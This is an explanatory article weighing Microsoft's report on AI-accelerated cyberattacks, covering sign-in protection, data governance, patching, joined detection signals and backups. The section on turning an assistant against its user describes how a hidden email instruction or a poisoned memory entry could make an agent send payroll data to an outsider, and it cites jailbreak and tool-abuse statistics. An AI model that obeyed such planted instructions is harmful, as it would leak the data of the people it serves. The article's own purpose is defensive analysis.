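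Cloud systems may also have older sign-in methods, which can remain available even if a company gives every employee a passkey. Storm-2949 used its Azure permissions to retrieve deployment passwords for several web applications, and keys that opened storage accounts without any further identity check. Microsoft recommends disabling the older sign-in methods for web applications and having databases use the central identity system.

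### What the 99% figure counts

Microsoft made a much stronger claim for sign-in protection in its launch post for the 2025 edition. It said phishing-resistant MFA can stop over 99% of identity attacks, even when the attacker has the right password. This is plausible, but the figure depends on what Microsoft counts as an attack.

According to Red Sky Alliance's *AI identity hacking*, which summarises that edition, more than 97% of the identity attacks Microsoft observed were password attacks. In most malicious sign-in attempts, attackers guessed passwords on a large scale or tried ones leaked from other sites. A second factor stops nearly all of these attempts because the attacker has only a password. Any measure that stops password attacks will therefore block at least 97% of identity attacks, even if it does nothing about relayed sign-ins, stolen tokens or leaked application secrets.

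Attackers have also adapted to MFA. Microsoft's *Defending against evolving identity attack techniques* (2025) warned that modern phishing tries to defeat the sign-in process, and gave relayed sign-ins as its first example. Relayed sign-ins are rarer than password guesses but much more likely to succeed against an organisation that already uses ordinary MFA.

Storm-0940's campaign shows how misleading a count of attempts can be. The attackers made 151,000 failed password guesses and reached 2,250 tenants through ConnectWise. If each guess and each tenant counts as one attack, password guessing made up 98.5% of the campaign. MFA for employees could have blocked all of those guesses, but the attackers would still have signed in to all 2,250 tenants.

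## Controlling data and the AI systems that can reach it

In many organisations, employees can open far more files than they need or know about. A colleague may have shared a folder with the whole company for a project years ago and never changed the setting. Such open access did limited harm while few people knew where to look. In the report's takeaways, Microsoft argues that protecting data matters more now that AI systems can "reach and act on sensitive information at unprecedented scale".

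Microsoft recommends data governance, which means knowing what data an organisation holds and controlling who and what may find, use and share it. Geller named this and identity as the two main priorities. In the report's introduction, Microsoft treats protecting data as part of preparing for AI. Ten of the 22 pages in the AI chapter deal with securing AI systems and with attacks on them.

### How an assistant finds a forgotten file

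When an employee asks a typical workplace AI assistant a question, the software searches the documents that the employee's account can open for the passages closest in meaning to the question. It passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. A properly built assistant doesn't show people files they couldn't have opened themselves, but it can't distinguish a file that the company meant to share from one that somebody shared by mistake.

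Suppose a company with 2,000 employees has a spreadsheet of everyone's pay in an old project folder that all staff can open. The file is called "review_final_v3", and its columns have headings like "base" and "variable", so employees used to find it only by chance. Now someone in marketing can ask the company's AI assistant what people in sales earn, and the assistant can find the spreadsheet by searching for meaning, even if the word "salary" appears nowhere in it. Ordinary search already exposed files with more obvious names, but the assistant makes it more dangerous to give all staff access to a file like this.

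An intruder benefits even more than a curious employee, because the intruder starts out knowing little about the company. *Microsoft prévient et alerte* (Boero, 2026) reports that nearly three quarters of intrusion attempts target people and their login details. An attacker who gets into an employee's account can search everything the employee is allowed to open, perhaps with the employee's own assistant. The attacker can also bring their own agent, so a company that refuses to buy an assistant still has this problem.

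Passwords in shared files may also help the attacker reach other systems. Markovic (2026), in *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*, reports that in 52.2% of intrusions that began with valid accounts, the attackers collected more credentials once inside. The figure doesn't separate passwords in documents from those saved in browsers, but a list of passwords in a shared folder is among the easiest credentials to steal.

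As long as all 2,000 employees can open the pay file, an attacker can reach it with any stolen account. If only six payroll staff can open it, an account stolen at random has a 0.3% chance of working, and ten have about a 3% chance between them. The real improvement is smaller, because attackers don't choose at random and payroll staff are obvious targets, but the attacker now has to identify and deceive particular people.

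### How often intruders go after data

Attackers "sought to steal data" in 80% of the incidents that Microsoft's security teams investigated in the year to June 2025, according to the company's launch post for the 2025 edition. In a January release about the same edition, Microsoft (2026) described the 80% as incidents that "involved data theft or leakage".

These descriptions differ because only the first covers failed thefts and only the second covers accidental leaks. The share of incidents in which an intruder took data could therefore be below 80%. The 2026 edition gives a separate figure for data theft in a later year, so the 80% figure is not a substitute for it.

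Most of these thieves probably wanted money. According to the launch post, extortion or ransomware drove at least 52% of attacks with a known motive, while espionage alone accounted for 4%. An extortionist can use anything the victim would pay to keep private, even a forgotten pay file, whereas a spy may need one particular document.

### How attackers turn an assistant against its user

Attackers can also steal data through an assistant without taking over anyone's account. A language model receives the user's request and the documents it reads as one run of text, and it can't always tell which parts are instructions from the user. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In general terms, it could work like this against the payroll manager:

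1. The attacker sends the manager an email with a hidden passage that tells any AI system to look up salaries and send them to an outside address.
2. The manager asks the assistant to summarise the morning's email.
3. The assistant reads the hidden passage with everything else, and the model may treat it as part of the task.
4. If the assistant can open the pay file and send messages, it can carry out the instruction with the manager's own access.

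The manager doesn't have to click anything, and multifactor sign-in doesn't help because the manager has already signed in. The theft fails if the model ignores the instruction, but an attacker can try different wordings on thousands of people. It also fails if the assistant can't open the pay file, can't read text from outsiders or can't send anything out. A company can control these conditions more reliably than it can control how the model responds, though each restriction makes the assistant less useful.

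Many agents also keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferred format or a supplier's contact details. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false entry into these notes, such as a record that the finance team has approved sending pay reports to an outside address. The agent may still act on the false entry weeks later, even if the manager deletes the email that planted it.

Microsoft's cheat sheet reports that email is the main route for memory poisoning that the company's red team has observed, and that an attacker who can place content where an agent reads can often get it into the agent's memory too. After such an attack, a company has to inspect and correct the agent's memory as well as remove the message. The red team's tests also showed that asking people to approve an agent's actions is not a complete safeguard.

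### What attackers tried on Azure

According to the cheat sheet, four techniques made up about 90% of the attack activity against AI workloads in Azure, which are the AI models and applications that run in Microsoft's cloud. The descriptions below give the usual meaning of each term.

| Technique | Share of observed attack activity | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious link injection | 52% | Gets a harmful link into what the AI system reads or produces |
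| Jailbreaks | 16% | Manipulates the model into bypassing its safety rules |
| Tool and agent abuse | 12% | Makes the system misuse functions it is connected to, such as sending email |
| Identity and credential abuse | 10% | Uses stolen keys or accounts to reach the system |

Links probably rank so high partly because they are easy to detect. Security software can compare a web address with a list of known bad ones, but it can't identify a false memory written in ordinary prose that way. Some of the jailbreaks may come from curious users who want a chatbot to say something forbidden, and these do a company little harm.

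The shares measure how often Microsoft saw each technique, not how often it worked or how much damage it did. Abuse of tools and credentials makes up only 22% of the activity, but it can do much more damage than a link that nobody follows. Microsoft says that attackers can exploit AI to run malicious commands and to steal data and "AI serving capacity", which means running their own requests at the victim's expense.

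In its April post, Microsoft predicted that agents and the systems around them would become the most attacked part of a company. The Azure figures can't test this prediction because they break down attacks on AI systems without comparing them with attacks on email, servers or laptops. The cheat sheet reports that 82% of leaders plan to use agents more widely within 12 to 18 months, which would give attackers more agents to target.

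### Stolen chat histories

Employees put confidential material into chatbots when they ask for help with a contract, a program or a spreadsheet. The chat records can be as valuable as the original files, and a thief can steal the records without having access to the files.

In December 2025, researchers found two Chrome extensions that were secretly copying conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) reports that one of them had 600,000 downloads and carried Google's "Featured" badge, which suggested it was trustworthy. Underhill's *900,000 Users Hit as Chrome Extensions Steal AI Chat Data* (2026) credits the security company OX Security with the discovery and notes that the malware asked users to consent to some data collection. The extensions are no longer in Chrome's store, but removing them doesn't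 recover the chats they had already copied.

Microsoft wrote in March that the extensions also recorded the full addresses of the pages people visited. Inside a company, such addresses can reveal the names of projects and documents. Microsoft warned that the chats could expose program code, internal procedures and strategic discussions. In its cheat sheet, Microsoft says that chat histories often contain credentials too, which a thief may be able to use to sign in to other systems.

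Other researchers reported nearly 900,000 installs of the extensions, and Microsoft's telemetry showed them in more than 20,000 organisations' tenants. Even if every install had been on a work account, the average would be fewer than 45 per tenant, and many people must have installed the extensions at home. Most affected organisations therefore probably had few exposed employees, though even one could have pasted in an important password.

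Markovic gives lower figures from the annual report, with more than 600,000 installs and almost 10,000 organisations. They cover only one extension, evidently the more popular of the two, so they don't contradict the combined totals.

AI browsers, which have a built-in assistant that can read pages and often act on them, create a related risk. According to the cheat sheet, more than 40% of organisations in Microsoft's data use them daily, and a May 2026 analysis found that they were the entry point for incidents involving 57 malware families. A malware family is a group of related programs, so the analysis could cover 57 incidents or many thousands. People also download malware through ordinary browsers, and without the same count for those, the figure doesn't show that the AI features made anything worse.

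### Closing the pay file, step by step

Microsoft advises organisations to reduce excess sharing, base access on how sensitive the data is, apply least privilege, and govern how people and AI systems find, use and share data. A company could apply this advice to the pay file in seven steps.

Controlling data starts with finding it. Software can search shared drives, mailboxes, chat channels and databases for things that look like salaries, bank details or passwords. In this example, it finds the spreadsheet in the old project folder.

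The company then classifies the file, for example as "confidential: payroll", usually with a label that other software can read. Finding and classifying the file isn't enough to protect it, because an employee in marketing can still ask about salaries and get an answer.

The next step is to remove the excess sharing, which makes the biggest difference for the least effort. Once someone changes the folder's access from "all staff" to the six people in payroll, the marketing employee's assistant can no longer find the file.

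However, a payroll clerk might copy the file into an open team channel the following week. If the file's label stays with the copy and the company's systems enforce it, people outside payroll still can't open the copy. Least privilege narrows access further within the payroll team, since a manager who handles one region needs only that region's pay data.

The payroll manager's assistant still has to read some salaries, and it also reads email from strangers. The company can forbid it to send pay data to outside addresses, or to open pay files while it is handling outside email. The first rule would stop the hidden instruction in the earlier example from working, but it would also stop the manager from using the assistant to send figures to the company's outside accountants.

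Logs record which files an agent opened, for whom, and where it sent the results. In its April post, Microsoft called the ability to audit agents' decisions "a governance requirement today". It also warned that organisations can't defend their agents without knowing which ones they have. A log that stores an assistant's full answers about salaries can itself expose pay data, so it needs the same protection as the pay files.

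Finally, the company deletes what it no longer needs. A rule that clears old project folders after a few years also removes copies that the first search missed. Payroll records that the company must keep by law can go into an archive that assistants don't search.

The table follows two people's assistants through these steps. Each row includes the measures in the rows above it.

| The company has ... | Marketing employee asks about salaries | Hidden instructions reach the payroll manager's assistant |
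|---|---|---|
| Done nothing | Learns everyone's pay | Everyone's pay can leak |
| Found the file | Learns everyone's pay | Everyone's pay can leak |
| Classified it | Learns everyone's pay | Everyone's pay can leak |
| Removed the excess sharing | Learns nothing, unless a copy is open elsewhere | Everyone's pay can leak |
| Enforced labels and least privilege | Learns nothing, even from new labelled copies | One region's pay can leak |
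| Limited what agents may read and send | No further change | The assistant can't send pay data outside |
| Logged the use of data | The company can see the attempt | The company can trace what the assistant read |
| Deleted old files | Forgotten copies are gone too | Less to lose if a limit fails |

Correcting sharing settings solves the marketing employee's case but doesn't help with the payroll manager's. If a company corrects those settings and then gives powerful agents to the people with the most access, it moves much of the risk to a few accounts.

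### What the advice costs and where it fails

Microsoft's takeaway on data gives no estimate of how much these measures reduce losses. The best evidence from actual attacks concerns limits on access, which blocked some of the AI searches in the s1ngularity attack and two of Storm-2949's steps. Neither case shows whether labels or regular access reviews help.

A company could test these controls itself by reviewing a random half of its departments, then counting how many sensitive files an ordinary employee's AI assistant can find in the reviewed and unreviewed departments. This would measure exposure but not losses, which would take data from many companies because a single company seldom has enough breaches to compare.

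The labor required depends mostly on how much people have to check by hand. If the company in the example has two million files and an employee spends a minute on each, the job takes about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for about 18 people. If it checks only 3,000 folders open to all staff and spends ten minutes on each, the job takes 500 hours. Starting with the most widely shared folders takes much less time and deals with the files that the most accounts can reach.

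Whether a larger programme is worth the money depends on what a breach would cost. Virtualization Review cites IBM's 2025 average of $4.4 million. At that cost, a programme costing $220,000 a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by five percentage points. But Virtualization Review doubts that the average applies to the 98% of businesses with fewer than 1,000 staff, because a loss that large would ruin most of them, and most breaches don't. If a breach would cost a small firm $100,000, the same programme wouldn't pay for itself even if it prevented one every year. The firm could still spend a day restricting access to folders that everyone can open.

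When sensitive files are rare, automatic labelling can flag more files wrongly than correctly. Suppose 10,000 of a company's million files are sensitive, and its software catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. It correctly labels 9,500 files and wrongly labels 19,800, so about two thirds of its "confidential" labels are wrong. Employees who keep losing access to harmless files will learn to override the labels. The 500 sensitive files that the software missed stay open, and people may assume these files are safe because they have no label.

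Exceptions weaken the rules more gradually. For example, an auditor may need the pay file for a month, or a manager may cover for a colleague on leave. If the company grants ten such exceptions a week and never ends them, it has 520 after a year. An expiry date on each one prevents this. Access reviews are meant to catch other permissions that people no longer need, but a manager who has to confirm 300 permissions in a morning may approve them all.

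None of these controls work well when employees use AI tools that the company hasn't approved. If someone in payroll pastes salaries into a personal chatbot account, the text loses the file's label and permissions, and the company's logs may not record it. The company can block the best-known chatbots on work computers, but employees can still photograph the screen or retype the figures on their own phones. Overly strict rules can make this worse, because an employee whose approved assistant is blocked from opening an ordinary budget has a good reason to try an unapproved one.

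## Patching, detecting and recovering at the speed of the attacks

Tighter control of accounts and data limits what an intruder can do, but some intruders will still get in. The organisation then has to notice them, stop them and repair the damage. Microsoft advises organisations to prepare for AI by strengthening their basic security and protecting their data, to secure the AI systems they use, and to defend with AI by connecting their security data so that they can investigate and respond faster.

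The report also sets ten priorities, which Microsoft's cheat sheet lists. In shortened form, they are:

1. Make cyber risk a matter for the board.
2. Protect the accounts of people, applications and agents.
3. Keep track of AI tools and control the data they can reach.
4. Find internet-facing systems continuously and patch them quickly.
5. Join security signals from different systems.
6. Manage threats and vulnerabilities in one continuous programme.
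7. Run tests that assume an intruder is already inside.
8. Check where software components come from.
9. Share threat information with trusted partners and the police.
10. Prepare for slow changes, such as replacing encryption that quantum computers could break.

Only the third priority is mainly about AI, and most of the list would have been good advice before language models existed. Recovery is not a separate priority but comes up under the first, as something to report to the board, although Microsoft calls resilience "a core outcome of cybersecurity planning" in its takeaways.

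Microsoft offers tools as well as advice for securing AI, the second part of the scheme. Its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit checks each of an agent's attempted actions against a written policy, blocks forbidden ones and records every decision, according to a Microsoft developer post.

### From counting patches to managing exposure

Microsoft wants security teams to report how much exposure they have removed, how much more of their systems they can monitor, and how much faster they deal with problems. Teams often report how many patches they have installed instead.

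Security teams that plan around the total number of vulnerabilities can miss a rise in critical ones. SecureWorld's *2026 Microsoft Vulnerabilities Report* (2026) reports that, in a yearly count by the security company BeyondTrust, the number of Microsoft vulnerabilities fell by 6% to 1,273, while the number rated critical doubled from 78 to 157.

Exposure management starts with an inventory, because nobody can patch a server they have forgotten. The team then ranks flaws by how likely an attacker is to reach and use them, and by what the attacker would gain. This invented company has four flaws to deal with on a Monday morning:

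| Flaw | Machines | Can an outsider reach it? | Attacks reported? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access gateway | 2 | Yes | Yes | Patch or disconnect today |
| Online shop, rated "medium" | 4 | Yes | No | Patch tomorrow |
| Internal database, rated "critical" | 30 | Only from inside the network | Yes | Restrict connections today, patch this week |
| Drawing program on laptops | 900 | Only if someone opens a malicious file | No | Update automatically within two weeks |

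If the team updated only the laptops, it could report 96% of the affected machines as patched, but both direct routes in from the internet would still be open. Fixing only the gateway and the shop would close both routes, even though they make up just 0.6% of the affected machines.

The ranking also has to reflect how systems connect. If the shop's servers can reach the internal database, an intruder who takes them over can attack the database next. SecureWorld therefore advises teams to map the paths that lead to powerful permissions.

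Microsoft's data partly support patching internet-facing systems first. According to its cheat sheet, the attackers in the JadePuffer-like, AI-orchestrated intrusions it had seen consistently got in through exposed services with known vulnerabilities. However, the October campaigns with ARTEX that used a backup supplier's credentials and keys from GitHub didn't depend on an unpatched server.

Patching does even less against ordinary intrusions. In data from Microsoft's Defender Experts service, 30% of initial access came from users running something malicious, 20% from valid accounts, 13% from commands that users pasted and 11% from phishing. These add up to 74%, so perfect patching would have prevented at most about a quarter of the break-ins, though it could have made it harder for some of the other intruders to spread.

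A team that can't patch a flaw immediately can shield it by switching off the vulnerable feature, blocking certain requests or letting only a few machines connect. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), an account of the company's November product announcements, introduces an automated version called vulnerability shielding. For each vulnerable machine, the AI system picks the narrowest protection it predicts will work. During an active attack, it applies that protection without waiting for a person.

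The feature is still in preview, and Microsoft's announcement gives no figures for how many attacks it stops. A filter that blocks one way of triggering a flaw may miss another. A shield can also make the permanent fix seem less urgent, so it's worth measuring time to mitigate and time to patch separately. If the invented company learns of the gateway flaw at 09:00 on Monday, shields it at 13:00 and patches it at 09:00 on Thursday, its time to mitigate is four hours and its time to patch is 72 hours.

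The new metrics can mislead too. A company that patches 99 servers in a day and forgets the hundredth for a year has a median patch time of one day. A server missing from the inventory adds nothing to measured exposure, so a company can appear more exposed when it improves its inventory.

A manager who looks only at an overall score can miss serious problems. For a demonstration, Microsoft staff built a deliberately malicious server that offered tools to AI agents, including tools designed to leak credentials. Microsoft's evaluation software gave the server 86 out of 100, even though the detailed results listed one critical problem and 33 high-priority ones.

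### How joined signals reveal an intrusion

An email filter records messages, software on a laptop records which programs run, and an identity service records sign-ins. An intruder who moves between these systems may leave only one slightly odd event in each. The following example is an invented intrusion at a company with 5,000 employees.

| Time | What happens | Who or what records it | Possible innocent explanation |
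|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | 300 newsletters arrive in an accountant's inbox | Email filter | Ordinary spam |
| 10:14 | An outside caller named "IT Support" rings her on Teams | Calling service | A supplier's help desk |
| 10:19 | She installs a remote-management program | Laptop software | Someone is fixing a fault |
| 10:21 | The program lists her permissions and network drives | Laptop software | Part of the same repair |
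| 10:26 | Her account signs in from a new address | Identity service | She is travelling |
| 10:31 | Her account opens a shared file of passwords | Cloud storage | Normal work |
| 10:40 | An application's account starts deleting backups | Cloud management log | A clean-up job |

The pace is realistic, since attackers who succeed with such a call can have the remote-management program installed and finish looking around within two minutes, according to Microsoft's cheat sheet. Microsoft also considers an unapproved program of this kind one of the most reliable signs, partway through an attack, that a person is running an intrusion.

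Security software can link the events because they share the accountant's name, her laptop or an internet address, and happen close together. Suppose on a normal day 100 of a company's 5,000 employees get a call from outside support staff, 20 install a remote-management program and 250 sign in from a new address. That makes 370 events to check. If the three kinds of event were unrelated, all three would happen to the same employee on the same day only about once in 50 days (5,000 × 2% × 0.4% × 5% = 0.02 employees a day).

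In practice, the events aren't independent. A genuine repair often involves both a call and a remote-management program, so false alarms would be more frequent than this. The software could rule out many of them by checking whether the help desk had opened a request for that laptop.

By 10:26 the software has enough evidence to act. If it isolates the laptop, disables the account and cancels its sessions at 10:27, the intruder doesn't get to the password file. If nothing is done until an analyst opens the case at 11:00, the intruder will already have been deleting backups for 20 minutes.

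An organisation can only join signals that it collects. If the caller had rung the accountant's personal phone, the second event would be missing. Products from different vendors also record the same account in different formats, and someone has to translate these before software can compare them. Microsoft announced a preview feature that translates them as the data arrive.

Supplier attacks are harder to spot because the sign-ins may look routine, as they did when Storm-0940 used the ConnectWise backup application. Unusual behaviour after the sign-in can still reveal the intruder. SecureWorld's *Decoding the Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025* recommends watching for signs such as a sudden gain in privileges or sign-ins from two places too far apart to travel in the time between them.

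Microsoft's cheat sheet describes a case, Storm-2885, in which an attacker used a privileged cloud account to close security alerts and lower their severity. Microsoft concludes that the systems for handling alerts belong in the most protected tier of administration, alongside the directory. Otherwise, an attacker with one stolen administrator account could defeat detection that relies on joining signals.

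Microsoft calls sharing and combining signals "one of the highest-leverage strategic variables" for defenders. It also sells products that do this, and they work most easily with its own email, identity and cloud services. The reasoning holds for any vendor's products, but ranking this above other defences is Microsoft's judgement. Neither the takeaways nor the cheat sheet compares losses at companies that combine their signals with losses at those that don't.

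### What defensive AI does now

Much of a security team's work is deciding which alerts to read. Microsoft now uses a machine-learning model to give each incident (a group of related alerts) a priority score from 0 to 100. The score is based on factors such as the importance of the affected machine and any link to ransomware. Incidents above 85 appear in red, and the analyst can see which factors produced the score.

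In the next stage, language models summarise incidents, write searches for related activity and help develop new detection rules, according to Microsoft's cheat sheet. A model could draft a timeline of the accountant's case in seconds, while an analyst might take half an hour. The analyst would still have to check the draft, because a plausible summary can leave out an important event.

When a joined incident passes a set level of confidence, the software can automatically isolate a device, disable an account, revoke its sessions or quarantine cloud resources. Microsoft has extended this containment to developers' AI tools. If a criminal takes over a developer's GitHub account by device code phishing and misuses the developer's AI assistant through it, Defender can disable the account.

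Microsoft's announcements describe these features but do not report how many intrusions they stopped, how much time they saved or how often they acted wrongly. In the 2026 report, Microsoft's incident responders found that detection had become slower, with a statistically significant rise in dwell time, the period an intruder spends inside an organisation's systems before being noticed.

That rise could happen even if defensive AI is working. Organisations mostly call in incident responders after their own defences have missed something. If automatic containment ends more attacks within minutes, fewer of those short cases reach the responders, and the average dwell time of the remaining cases goes up. Attackers who use valid accounts may also be harder to notice. To find out whether the software helps, Microsoft would have to compare similar customers with and without it.

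Automatic actions also do harm when they are wrong. Suppose acting on a false alarm costs C and acting on a real attack prevents a loss of L. Acting is worthwhile on average when the probability of a real attack is above C ÷ (C + L). The costs in this table are invented.

| Automatic action | Cost if there is no attack | Loss prevented if there is one | Act above this probability |
|---|---|---|---|
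| Isolate one laptop | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% |
| Disable a finance manager's account at month end | $5,000 | $50,000 | 9% |
| Shut down the ordering system | $200,000 | $300,000 | 40% |

A single confidence threshold for every action would therefore be a mistake. The formula also leaves out the effect on staff. Employees whose laptops are repeatedly isolated over false alarms will press managers to switch the system off, so a company might reasonably require much more than 0.4% confidence before isolating a laptop.

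Microsoft recommends human oversight for high-risk actions. Waiting for a person brings back some of the delay, especially at night. A sensible compromise is to let software take small, reversible steps immediately and ask a person about the rest. In the invented intrusion, the software could isolate the accountant's laptop at once but wake an administrator before shutting down a production database.

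Attackers can also exploit defensive AI. An attacker could make innocent accounts look compromised so that the software locks out the whole finance department. A model that triages suspicious emails is vulnerable to prompt injection, such as hidden instructions in an email to classify it as harmless. A company can reduce this risk by not letting the model close serious alerts on its own.

### Backups that an attacker can't delete

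If nobody stops the intruder before 10:40, the company needs a backup that the intruder can't reach with the stolen accounts. Storm-0501 deleted its victim's backups along with the original data in 2025. A second copy in the same cloud account helps if a disk fails or an employee deletes the wrong folder, but it offers little protection from an intruder with permission to delete both.

Deletion locks offer partial protection. An Azure administrator can lock a resource so that attempts to delete it fail, which prevents accidental deletions and stops an attacker whose account can manage storage but can't change locks. However, anyone with the Owner role can remove the lock first. At the rate Storm-3168 made its deletion requests, an attacker with that role would need about 14 minutes to delete 100 locked storage accounts, instead of seven if they were unlocked. A lock on a storage account also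 doesn't protect the files inside it, which an intruder may be able to delete separately.

Immutable storage is stronger. The company sets a retention period, such as 60 days, and nobody, not even its own administrators, can change or delete the copy until the period ends. But the company also can't delete data it stored by mistake, and has to pay for the space. It could also keep copies in a separate cloud account, with different administrators and passwords, or on a disk or tape that it disconnects from the network.

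Companies also need backups from before the intruder got in. If an intruder was inside for 40 days and the company keeps copies for 30, every copy may contain the intruder's hidden accounts or malware. The rise in dwell time makes this more likely. Keeping one copy a month for a year costs much less than keeping every daily copy, and gives the company an older version to compare with the recent ones.

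The company in the example may recover slowly even with a good copy. Restoring 20 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 44 hours at best. If the last backup ran at 02:00, the company also loses more than eight hours of that morning's work. It can shorten the delay by using a faster connection or restoring the most important systems first, and it can lose less work by backing up more often.

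A company learns how long recovery takes by rehearsing it. It should restore whole systems to clean machines several times a year, time the process and correct what goes wrong. A rehearsal might reveal that the only key to the encrypted backups is stored on one of the servers those backups are meant to restore, or that no application will start until the directory service is running. Either problem does little harm in a rehearsal but could add days to a real recovery.

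The company also has to patch the flaw and replace any stolen credentials before it reconnects the restored systems. Otherwise the attacker can repeat the attack. JadePuffer's operator returned to the same Langflow server within weeks.

An extortionist who has stolen data can still threaten to publish it after the victim restores the files. Intruders can also get in through a backup service, as ConnectWise's customers found. Backups are safer if the credentials used to read data for them can't also delete finished copies.

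Microsoft uses "resilience" to mean recovery as well as the ability to "anticipate change" and to understand which outside systems an organisation depends on. For example, a shop that restores its own servers in a day still can't sell anything if its payment supplier is down. *The CISO imperative* (2025), which Microsoft published after the previous edition of the report, had already urged security chiefs to build resilience.

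### When a fast fix breaks something

Administrators have good reasons to delay updates. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. A company that installs updates without testing them may cause the kind of outage it was trying to prevent. Microsoft acknowledges in its cheat sheet that testing, coordinating and deploying changes safely is slow in complex organisations.

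Rolling out an update in stages limits the damage if the update is faulty. A company with 1,000 machines could update ten of them, watch for four hours, update another 100, watch for four more and then do the rest. An update that crashes every machine it's installed on would then crash ten instead of 1,000, though most machines would get the update about one working day later. This testing won't reveal a fault that appears only when the payroll program runs at the end of the month, so the company also needs a way to return to the old version.

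It makes sense, however, to patch or disconnect a gateway under active attack first and deal with any faults afterwards. Staff may lose remote access for a day if the patch breaks the gateway, but the company may lose far more if an intruder takes it over. Ranking by exposure lets a company risk a faulty patch on two machines while it tests the same day's other updates properly.

Installing updates to open-source components immediately can be dangerous, because attackers sometimes publish malicious versions. Developers who waited a day before updating Nx, for example, avoided the malicious releases. Microsoft's cheat sheet says that attacks on major open-source ecosystems occur about every ten days, and one campaign, Megalodon, put backdoors into 5,561 GitHub repositories in under six hours. A company could delay routine component updates by a few days and still install urgent security fixes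 as soon as it has checked that the announcement is genuine.

Official patching deadlines may now be too long for the most exposed systems. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, which the National Cyber Security Centre backs, has long given organisations 14 days to install updates for critical and high-risk flaws. A company that meets this deadline can still be exposed for most of that time if attacks begin early. Even so, meeting it would be a big improvement for many organisations.

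Small organisations have a staff shortage that better ranking of flaws can't solve. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,413 flaws that Microsoft fixed in October 2026 would take 235 hours, or nearly six working weeks, which is too long for a firm whose only IT specialist has other duties. Such a firm is usually better off turning on automatic updates and accepting that an update will occasionally break something. It can also move email and file storage to a provider that patches its own servers.

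Microsoft's answer is largely automation. Vulnerability shielding is on by default, so it could help customers who don't know about a flaw. But it only helps customers who have Defender, and if a shield stops a small firm's booking system from working, the firm may not have anyone who can identify the cause.

The firm could instead pay an outside company to watch its systems around the clock. That gives it skills it couldn't afford to employ, but the outside company needs powerful access to many customers' systems, which makes it an attractive target. The firm should keep at least one backup that its provider can't delete. Even a business with ten employees can copy its accounts and customer records to an encrypted disk every Friday and then unplug it.

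## How well the evidence supports the warning

Microsoft's warning combines three claims: attacks have become faster, AI is the cause, and attackers are benefiting before defenders do. Measuring how long attacks take would test the first. Testing the second requires a comparison with attackers who don't use AI, and testing the third requires measuring how both attackers and defenders benefit from AI. Microsoft's defensive advice can be sound even if the warning is wrong, so it isn't evidence for these claims.

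### How much faster attacks have become

To measure a fall "from days to minutes", Microsoft would have to choose a set of attacks, define when timing starts and stops, and report a typical time for each year. Cox and Yeh do none of this in the opening statement of Microsoft's report, and Coker gives no times either.

The published cases are only a rough check on the warning. Storm-1175 often needed days and JadePuffer's agent needed half an hour, but they started with such different access that comparing the times doesn't measure how much AI contributed. People can also be quick. In the passkey-themed intrusion that Microsoft timed, the attacker reached the mailbox 11 minutes after first trying to sign in, and Microsoft doesn't say that AI ran the tools.

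In the cases Microsoft timed, Storm-0940's agents took just under three hours to gain privileged access when they broke into whole organisations. "Days to hours" is therefore easier to defend for an entire intrusion, and "minutes" for single tasks within it.

The evidence that attackers exploit new flaws sooner is stronger and older. In its 2025 edition, Microsoft already wrote that attackers were using known vulnerabilities "at a faster pace than before", and Virtualization Review noted at the time that others had observed this too. This supports the claim that attacks are faster, but it also means the acceleration began well before ARTEX and JadePuffer, so AI agents can't be the whole explanation.

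### Three versions of 2025

Coker reports that attackers first got in through phishing in 23% of incidents in 2026, up from 7% in 2025. Break-ins through public-facing applications rose from 15% to 24%, while other social engineering fell from 15% to 7%. He thinks convincing AI-written messages are likely part of the reason for the rise in phishing, and that AI tools for finding vulnerabilities are likely linked to the rise in application break-ins.

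The starting figures don't match those Microsoft published a year earlier. The 2025 edition contained two sets, one in a table and another in its text, both from the company's incident-response investigations.

| Way in | 2025, from the old edition's table | 2025, from the old edition's text | 2025, from the new edition | 2026, from the new edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 6% | – | 7% | 23% |
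| Other social engineering | 10% | – | 15% | 7% |
| Those two together | 16% | 28% | 22% | 30% |
| Public-facing applications | 11% | 18% | 15% | 24% |

Virtualization Review summarised the old edition with the figures from its table, while Microsoft used the higher figures in its list of takeaways. Part of the gap may come from how Microsoft handled unsolved cases. Investigators couldn't identify how attackers got in for 20% of incidents, and the table's entries add up to only 82%. If we drop the unsolved cases and scale the other entries to 100%, public-facing applications come to 18%, which matches the text, but phishing and social engineering come to 26%, still below 28%.

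The combined share of phishing and social engineering rose by 14, eight or two percentage points, depending on which 2025 figure we use. The rise for public-facing applications depends less on that choice, at 13, nine or six points. However, the old table shows the share for public-facing applications falling from 16% to 11% the year before, when attackers already had AI tools, so it evidently moves by several points for reasons other than AI.

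Other statements suggest that Microsoft classifies incidents differently across its data sets. Coker reports Microsoft's view that malware on users' devices and exploit kits (packaged sets of attacks on browsers) were the main ways attackers got in during earlier years. The 2025 table lists neither, and its closest category, infection through a web page, accounts for 4%. For 2026, Microsoft's Defender Experts data put phishing at 11%, less than half of the 23% that Coker reports.

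Sources differ even on which initial access vector ranks first. KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft describes phishing emails as "still the top initial access vector". In Coker's figures, public-facing applications are one point ahead of phishing.

### How a share can change without AI

Part of the rise in phishing could come from changes in how investigators label incidents. If a caller from a fake help desk sends an employee a link to a false sign-in page, one investigator may file the case under social engineering and another under phishing. Phishing's share of incidents rose by 16 points in the new edition while the share for other social engineering fell by eight, so relabelling could account for up to half of the rise.

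The mix of victims may also have changed. As an extreme example, suppose phishing causes 5% of incidents at well-protected organisations and 25% at others. If the first group accounts for 90% of incidents one year and 10% the next, phishing's overall share rises from 7% to 23%, even though its share within each group stays the same.

No real change is likely to be that large, but some shares in Microsoft's data did change. Government agencies accounted for 17% of the attacks Microsoft counted in the first half of 2025 and 27% in the 2026 edition. Israel's share more than doubled, from 3.5% to 7.6%, as did Taiwan's, from 1.8% to 3.9%. These figures come from a different count than the 2025 table of how attackers got in, so they show only that such changes happen.

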